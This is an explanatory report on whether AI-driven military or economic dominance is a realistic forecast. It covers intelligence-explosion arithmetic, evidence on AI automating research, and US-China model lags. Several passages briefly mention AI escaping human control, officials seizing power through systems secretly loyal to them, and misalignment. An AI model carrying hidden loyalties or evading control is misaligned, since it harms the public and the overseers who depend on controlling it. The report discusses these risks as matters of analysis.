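# Is AI-driven military and economic dominance a realistic near-term forecast or a thought experiment?

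## What does it mean to say that AI could make one side dominant?

AI-driven dominance is the idea that whoever leads in advanced artificial intelligence could turn that lead into lasting power over everyone else, through arms, wealth or both. The idea began among philosophers and researchers concerned with the long-run risks of AI. Since the early 2020s, company executives, think tanks and US officials have used versions of it to argue for chip export controls, more data centers and lighter regulation, nearly always with China as the rival. These versions range in strength from the claim that the leader would sell more software than its competitors to the claim that it could disarm a nuclear power.

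Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all, or nearly all, of the cognitive work people do. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it more loosely as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Participants in a discussion summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that the risks build up as systems gain reasoning ability and autonomy, with no single milestone to wait for. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Compute is the processing power available to train and run AI systems. A country needs chips to build a strong model and more chips to use it.

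It matters a great deal whether a claim about dominance concerns AGI or superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) analyzed superintelligence because it offers the clearest case for military advantage. They point out that a state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from inventing it first. If the gains came gradually, as in the Industrial Revolution, other states could probably keep rough military parity.

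### A ladder of claims

The weakest version of the claim is that AI gives the leading country an edge because it has better models, more chips or wider use than its rival. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the leading US AI company Anthropic, reports an edge of at least several months for the best American systems over the best Chinese ones, based on estimates the company calls uncertain. Mateusz, a researcher who wrote on the subject at the think tank Convergence Analysis, describes a larger edge that would still not give a country control. It might improve the country's bargaining position, or make eventual victory in a war likely but with heavy losses.

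"Robust military superiority" goes further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the phrase in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined a coalition of democracies that would use military superiority as a threat and a share in AI's benefits as an incentive, until its adversaries preferred a bargain to a fight. Read literally, the phrase means that the coalition would win a war, though its enemies might still be able to hurt it. Mateusz takes Amodei to mean total dominance, and the essay gives this reading some support because it also looks forward to a "durable advantage" and an "eternal 1991".

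Decisive economic advantage describes a process, whereas the other terms describe a balance of strength. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, defined it as a regime in which AI capability, deployment and capital reinforce one another, so that the gap keeps widening and the follower can no longer restore the balance. In a companion essay of the same title, Sytsma writes that this is "not the same as being ahead". A country with twice its rival's income lacks the advantage if the gap is closing, while a country only slightly ahead may be on the way to it if the gap is self-reinforcing. The concept covers income but not arms, so it fits the ladder only loosely. A country could have a decisive economic advantage and still face a rival with a working nuclear arsenal.

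A decisive military advantage is superiority so great that a rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could not resist or credibly retaliate. Katzke and Futerman conclude that AI must do two things to create such an advantage. It must produce a very rapid leap in military capability, because a slow climb would give other states time to build their own systems or interfere, and it must undermine nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asserted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Specialists in international security are less sure. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or would mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands, which would spread power more widely.

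The strongest form of dominance is decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The holder must be able to prevail over everyone, not just one rival, and then keep others from catching up, for example by forcing every other advanced AI program to stop. Bostrom calls one possible result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Being able to destroy a country does not mean being able to run it. Mateusz would set a higher bar for those who want the United States to win such a position, because they presumably want it to do so without unacceptable moral harm.

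### Who would hold the advantage

Bostrom's definition does not specify who would be dominant. Amodei has a bloc of democracies in mind. A company could also become dominant. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes an investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best 2025/26 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a few executives or officials might use advanced AI to seize power inside a state, perhaps through systems secretly loyal to them. The AI itself might also escape human control, and then no country would be dominant.

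Most of the debate concerns states, mainly the United States and China. States own the nuclear weapons and the armies, and they can tax, regulate or take over a company that gets too far ahead. Other possible holders of dominance still matter to the argument about states, because a government would gain little from winning if a small group controlled its AI.

### From philosophy to policy

When Bostrom introduced his term in *Superintelligence* (2014), many people pictured a single project setting off an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research and so produces better AI at a rising pace. That project would quickly pull ahead of the rest of the world. Skeptics found this unrealistic and expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution, with progress spread over many projects and shared through trade and theft.

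Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the skeptics' premise of a soft takeoff but argued that one side could still become dominant. He reasoned that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it stood 30 years earlier. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months would give the same advantage. He argued that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much, and that investors would support a laboratory for years without sales, so the leader could keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. On these assumptions, he put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate at 30 percent or more. He later withdrew a central step in the argument because he had confused a lead measured in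 ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone moves faster, the same number of secret discoveries amounts to a lead of fewer months.

Aschenbrenner revived the abrupt version in June 2024, claiming that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. Amodei's essay followed in October. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Mateusz reports that the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government sought AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

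By then, parts of the US government had accepted the idea. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, three ideas spread together in policy circles after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and the first to build it would gain lasting dominance. These ideas gave the Biden administration a reason to keep advanced chips from China. In January 2025, the *AGI Memo* from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank linked to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, described two economies "openly competing for global leadership in AGI" and wrote of the need to maintain US dominance.

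Under President Trump, officials kept the word "dominance" but used it in a weaker sense. The AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by describing a race "to achieve global dominance in AI". Yet David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, described victory as a world that runs on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. Sacks is describing market share, which might contribute to a decisive economic advantage but has little to do with disarming anyone. Readers therefore cannot assume that "dominance" in an official document means what Bostrom meant by it.

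Publications from 2026 describe AI dominance in different ways. Anthropic's May paper argued that the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that an advantage in compute compounds into a durable lead in AI. The same paper describes the competition as "an ongoing contest for advantage" rather than a race with a finish line. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the export controls it recommends, since they restrict its Chinese competitors. At RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warned that expecting an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" is itself dangerous, because it could drive states into an all-out race. It is also unclear whether Beijing shares that expectation. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are pursuing AI as a general-purpose technology, not AGI. Stokes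 finds the picture more mixed, with AGI moving up Beijing's list of priorities but still far from the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

### Three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on advanced AI into three doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, the first actor to develop superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. AI would take over AI research, so even a small lead would widen until nobody could close it. The leader's systems would then design new weapons and defenses, and the leader could easily neutralize its opponents. For this doctrine, they mainly cite Aschenbrenner, Amodei, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compared a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

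Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept most of this account of what AI will be able to do, but they expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, with extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Roman Yampolskiy and Connor Leahy argue along these lines, and the pioneering AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have given similar warnings. Under the replacement doctrine, AI does a growing share of human work, with large and perhaps painful effects on jobs and wealth, but it does not produce a weapon that lets one actor prevail over all others. The Chinese planners who compare AI to the steam engine and electricity seem closest to this view.

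The paper that proposes the taxonomy acknowledges that its categories overlap. For example, Hendrycks and his co-authors make the conquistador comparison but also warn that a full-throttle attempt at self-improving AI would probably end in loss of control. A collection of quotations can show that people hold these positions, but not how many do. It is more useful for identifying where they disagree. Someone who doubts dominance may doubt that AI will become so powerful, or that anyone could control it if it did, and evidence against one doubt does not weaken the other.

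### How AGI might change national power

Between having a capability and having power lies a step that the dominance doctrine tends to take quickly. Stokes slows it down. Possession of AGI, he argues in the CNAS report, "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, at a cost that beats the alternatives, and sometimes the conversion might not work at all. He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

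- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- consolidated influence over the global information environment;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, where AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend;
- downstream political effects.

A country could lose ground through some of these mechanisms. Losing control of an AI system would hurt the state that built it, perhaps before any other. A society that automates quickly may also become harder to govern, which is why Stokes recommends programs to cushion the social effects. The case for dominance rests mostly on economic growth and military capability, and assumes that the other mechanisms don't wipe out the gains.

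Stokes also divides the future into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and both have it. Dominance would have to take hold in the third phase, so whether it happens depends mostly on how long that phase lasts. He warns that the phases might blur if no one can observe a clear moment when AGI arrives.

### Forecasts and thought experiments

A forecast has a date, a probability, and an event that outsiders can observe, so later events can provide evidence against it. A thought experiment is an argument about what would follow if some condition held, and it can be sound even if the condition never does. Mateusz makes nearly the same distinction between two theses. The "theoretical" thesis is that AI able to give a superpower decisive strategic advantage is possible in principle. The "practical" thesis is that the United States could build it under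 present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment. Mateusz doubts the practical thesis without having to refute the theoretical one.

Much of the best-known work is conditional by design. Stokes assumes that AGI arrives, without judging whether or when it will, and offers "informed speculation" about the rest. Sytsma presents his results as structural dynamics under idealized conditions, including AI that substitutes perfectly for human labor. Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive military advantage for the sake of argument, to show that a race for it would be dangerous even on the racers' own premises. Citing any of these works as evidence that dominance is likely would mean treating an assumption as a finding.

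Other claims fall in between. Kokotajlo gave a probability of 30 percent, but it depended on an assumed speed of progress and had no date. The Anthropic pitch had a date and a roughly observable outcome (nobody catches up) but no probability. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which is nearly a forecast, but his military claims depend on a superintelligence that comes later. A date alone does not make a claim a forecast. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors use the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing a policy proposal by writing out in detail how it might unfold. Such a scenario can contain many dates without predicting anything, and even the much-discussed *AI 2027* needs careful reading before it is treated as a forecast.

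### What a forecast of dominance needs

For dominance to become a forecast, five things have to come true within the stated period:

1. The capability arrives: someone builds AI strong enough for the kind of dominance claimed.
2. The leader's advantage grows faster than rivals can copy it, by imitation, published research, trade or theft.
3. The advantage converts into economic output or into arms, at scale and in time.
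4. Nuclear retaliation does not deter the leader, because AI has made it ineffective or unbelievable.
5. Counter-moves fail, whether rivals try sabotage, alliances, embargoes, a crash program of their own or a preventive attack.

The probability that every step happens is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. For illustration, five steps at 80 percent each give about 33 percent, and five at 50 percent give about 3 percent. The steps are linked, because a sudden leap to superintelligence would make nearly every later step more likely, while slow progress would make most of them less likely. Multiplying five separate estimates will therefore tend to give too low a total. Even so, high confidence that AGI is coming does not imply high confidence in dominance.

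The economic route needs fewer of these conditions. A country can outgrow its rivals without attacking them, so it doesn't need to defeat their nuclear deterrent. It may not need an intelligence explosion either. Sytsma finds one sufficient for decisive economic advantage but not necessary, since income from AI can pay for more hardware, which brings in more income. The gap could then widen even while rivals copy the leader's best models. Removing the nuclear condition raises the illustrative 80 percent chain to about 41 percent and the 50 percent chain to about 6 percent. But the leader also gains less, because its rivals are poorer by comparison but still have their missiles. To command them, it would have to turn its wealth into arms and overcome their nuclear deterrent.

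## Could a small lead in AI capability grow into a large one?

A lead in AI can grow in two ways. The follower may take more months to catch up, or each month of lead may come to mean a bigger difference in capability. Arguments for dominance rely mostly on the second. If AI took over AI research, a lead of a few months might mean as big a difference in capability as a lead of several years does today.

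### How AI could speed up AI research

AI developers can improve their models by using more compute or by finding better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency measures progress in algorithms, and it doubles when a model needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. They use a factor of three a year in their own calculation, though one estimate that covers every stage of development is a factor of ten a year.

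The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion runs as follows:

1. AI systems do part of the research: they write code, run experiments and analyze the results.
2. Their work adds to that of the human researchers, and together they find more efficient algorithms.
3. With these algorithms, the same chips produce a more capable model.
4. The new model does more of the research, or does it better, and the cycle starts again.

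Most technologies help improve themselves to some degree, as when engineers use computers to design computers. AI differs because once an AI can do research, a company can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, estimates that thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI and suggests that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

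A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Economists have measured this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady improvement has required ever more researchers. For progress to speed up, the AI workforce must grow faster than the problems get harder.

### When progress would accelerate

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) write in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI can do all of the research, progress will accelerate only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the quality of the software. The returns to research, or *r*, are the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort, so the condition is *r* > 1.

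The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that doubling software quality also doubles the effective number of AI researchers. The next doubling of quality takes more effort than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), but there are twice as many researchers to supply it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) / 2. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a constant percentage rate. Above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. Here is how long successive doublings would take if the first took seven months:

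| Returns to research (*r*) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 months | 9.4 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| 1.0 | 7 months | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1.2 | 7 months | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 1.9 | 7 months | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* borrows the names "foom" and "fizzle" for the accelerating and slowing cases. The table also shows that acceleration can be mild. At *r* = 1.9, the doubling time would fall to about a month in less than two years, while at *r* = 1.2 this would take more than four and a half years. Neither figure includes the initial jump in speed from adding millions of AI researchers to a few thousand human ones.

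Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI had automated AI research. The September paper makes a similar argument. According to Dong Jing's article *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the paper cites central estimates of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9, drawn from the history of three areas of AI research. If AI took over all AI research and *r* stayed in that range, progress might become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

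Those estimates only weakly support such a large conclusion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say experts disagree because they lack strong evidence, since the empirical work so far has used flawed data and models. The historical data also come from a period when people did the research and the supply of chips was growing quickly. They are a guide to a world with millions of AI systems doing research on a roughly fixed supply of chips only if chips matter little, which is the main point in dispute.

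### The compute objection

AI researchers learn by training models and seeing how they perform, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

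How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, but their results were inconclusive. AI companies could find out by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, though Cunningham and colleagues recognize that this would be expensive. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper.

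Compute may limit the use of new algorithms as well as their discovery. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency in the initial training of language models has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Some discoveries help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals the smaller of algorithmic quality and compute, multiplied by compute. With compute at 10, improving algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also increases.

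AI may also be good at only some parts of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost can fall by no more than half, however good AI gets at that process. Some software also has limited room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such improvements to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can help with the part that holds it back.

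Even a lasting acceleration might be confined to narrow tasks. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and tuning algorithms. An AI that excelled at these tasks could keep improving its successors without becoming much better at running a factory or planning a military campaign, for which good training data may be scarce. A country could therefore be far ahead in the capabilities that speed up AI research and only slightly ahead in those that bring wealth or power. Progress in narrow tasks might still spread to other areas, for example if such an AI discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

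If compute is the main constraint, a lead in algorithms matters less and a lead in chips matters more. The leader could still widen the gap through the loop Sytsma describes, in which income from AI pays for more chips, but building data centers and power plants takes longer than copying software. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loops that run through the wider economy to be slower for this reason.

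### What the 2026 evidence shows

The best evidence for the loop comes from the AI companies. According to Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors, Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. In July, it had said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company is unlikely to use so much scarce compute this way unless it thinks the work is useful.

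These figures show how much research AI does, but its effect on the pace of progress is harder to see. If AI completed 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require AI to do 90 percent of the work instantly. The companies also produce these figures themselves and have commercial reasons to present their models as capable. Still, a rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months is hard to explain by exaggeration alone, unless Anthropic changed how it counted.

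Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. For this to happen, the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

- the returns to research;
- the percentage by which research effort grows when AI capability grows by 1 percent;
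- the percentage by which capability grows when algorithmic efficiency grows by 1 percent.

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimated the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The remaining quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

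The observed gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though they think the loops are getting stronger.

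This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain numbers. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the returns to research come to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 percent, below the observed 9. If it has grown 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18 percent. The 9 percent figure is also uncertain, and probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point. The evidence leans against a self-sustaining acceleration at present but is far from ruling one out in the next few years.

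Measures of the models themselves don't settle the question either. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates by other organizations are closer to four months. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. If progress sped up again after that, METR's tests might not have detected it.

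The Epoch Capabilities Index currently has no such ceiling, and its growth rate has changed only once. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026 it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. So progress has been fast but roughly steady while AI took on much more of the research. The critic Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), also interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

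We would expect a steady rate if the loop were still weak, but other explanations also fit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "reproduction number" for AI progress, similar to the one epidemiologists use to judge whether an outbreak will grow. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in the next generation of models. This process can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. More money and chips can also produce rapid progress without any self-amplification. Chips have been increasing about 3.3-fold a year and staff at the leading companies two- to threefold, so the speed of recent progress is poor evidence that AI is driving it.

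Forecasters have given acceleration a modest chance. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert saw a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, gave it 8 percent. Both estimates may now be too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, though AI experts had also been too cautious. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a Defense One article from November, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year, but their forecast of a runaway loop adds no measurement of one.

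### What a lead of a few months is worth

Suppose the follower takes the same path as the leader but arrives *L* months later. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every *D* months, the leader's efficiency exceeds the follower's by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). The table below gives this factor for a four-month lead, along with a rough equivalent on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the relationship Cunningham and colleagues estimated.

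| Time for efficiency to double | Leader's advantage | Difference in index points |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 2.6 |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4.5 |
| 1 month | 16 times | 18 |

A doubling time of seven months is close to the common estimate of threefold progress a year, and four months is close to the tenfold estimate. Nobody has observed a doubling time of one month. Getting there from seven months would take a sevenfold speedup, somewhat less than the tenfold speedup that full automation could bring, according to the September paper.

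A 16-fold advantage means that the leader can reach a given level of capability with a sixteenth of the compute. It does not mean that the leader's AI is 16 times as intelligent, or that its economy or army is 16 times as strong. On the index, this advantage is slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A company that had Opus 4.8 while its competitors had only Claude 3.7 Sonnet would sell far more software. We cannot tell from the ratio whether a similar gap between much stronger systems would let a country find its rival's submarines. The ratio also leaves out how many chips each side has. If compute and algorithms are interchangeable, a follower with twice as much compute can cancel a twofold advantage in efficiency, but not a sixteenfold one.

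The calculation also assumes that the lead stays at four months while progress speeds up, which is the mistake Kokotajlo acknowledged. If both sides start working seven times as fast, the follower will also reach the leader's secret discoveries seven times as fast, so the lead shrinks from four months to about 17 days and the advantage stays at 1.5 times.

A small lead can grow into a large one only if the leader speeds up before the follower does. Suppose that AI can take over AI research once it reaches a certain level, and that the leader gets there four months before the follower. The leader's efficiency then doubles every month, while the follower's still doubles every seven months. By the time the follower reaches the same level, the leader has completed four doublings and is 16 times as efficient. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια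 πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors warn that a small lead could become a decisive advantage for a company or a state, presumably with this kind of case in mind. They also acknowledge that hardware limits, diminishing returns or the difficulty of automating everything could prevent an intelligence explosion.

The leader might not keep this advantage. Once the follower has automated its own research, it moves at the same pace, and the gap stops growing. If the leader then runs out of improvements to find, or compute to test them, the follower closes the gap within four months. The leader might have time to do something irreversible before the gap closes, but it would have to act while its systems were new and largely untested.

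A gradual acceleration would give rivals more time. Suppose the pace of progress rises smoothly from its present level, threefold a year, to ten times that pace over 18 months, and the follower goes through the same acceleration four months later. When the follower begins to accelerate, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.6, only slightly more than before. The factor is almost 4 after a year and about 17 after 18 months. Most of the leader's advantage would appear in the last six months, after its rivals had seen a year of unusually rapid progress.

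## How big are today's leads, and how fast do rivals catch up?

During 2026, the best Chinese models were between three and nine months behind the best American ones, depending on the test. The leading American companies were only weeks apart. For most of these figures, an evaluator takes the follower's new model, finds the earliest frontier model that did as well, and counts the months between the two releases. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 calls the result a backward-looking gap. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to match what the leader can do now. The argument for dominance depends on the forward-looking gap, but estimating it requires assumptions about the follower's future chips, staff and rate of progress.

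### Gaps between countries and companies

Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run them. The best American models are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compare this with an average of three months in Epoch's October 2025 analysis.

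A four-month lag is shorter than an 8-point gap would suggest, since the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year would take nearly seven months to cover 8 points. One likely reason is that the frontier rises in jumps, as new models come out. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026. The first closed model in Epoch AI's data to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out five months before Kimi. If the frontier had climbed smoothly from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, it would have passed 151.6 in late September, and Kimi's lag would be almost seven months. The scores are also imprecise. The likely range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the central estimates for every frontier model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro.

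The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found a larger gap. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, about eight months behind. It combined nine benchmarks using a method from educational testing that predicts a model's chance of answering a question correctly from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. On the resulting ability scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. This difference means that if DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than nine times in ten.

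DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's results help to explain the difference:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software problems) | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench (non-public software tasks) | 44% | 78% |
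| ARC-AGI-2 (non-public abstract puzzles) | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

Both models score near the top of the scale on the mathematics and science tests, so their scores can't differ much. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, or train on the questions by accident. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two governments in the race, so results from outside the United States are useful.

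The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which measures only hacking skills, reports that two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, lag the frontier by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 matched one from five months earlier. The institute also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well on this test as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had never been at the frontier in hacking, so its lag on this test was probably more than seven months.

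Leads between American companies are much shorter. By Epoch AI's count, the median model to top its index stayed there for seven weeks. In Epoch AI's scores, first place passed from Google to OpenAI in December 2025, back to Google in February 2026, and to OpenAI again two weeks later. The leader was often ahead by less than a point or two, well within the uncertainty of the scores.

### Why the figures differ

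The choice of test can double the measured lag of a single model. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, and so did CAISI in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb (2026), gives results based on the Intelligence Index compiled by the ranking company Artificial Analysis.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Earlier model it matched | Lag |
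|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Several subjects combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |

The longest lag is on the task that requires the most steps without human help. This might reflect a real weakness of Chinese models, but UK AISI treats results from its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

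Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, had an even more uneven record. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in July the model tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, which is based on which answers people prefer. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it far behind the best American models at hacking. Those models achieved the most serious kind of software break-in on 20 of 41 test cases on average, and Kimi K3 on none. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leaders. People comparing chatbot answers wouldn't notice this gap, which would matter to a military or intelligence agency.

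Percentage gaps on a benchmark are harder to interpret than time lags. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the US lead on the LiveBench test at 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, with Anthropic scoring 83.4 and DeepSeek 81.1 (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). A gap like this shrinks as both sides approach the maximum score, even if the follower isn't catching up on harder tasks. Later that month, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking.

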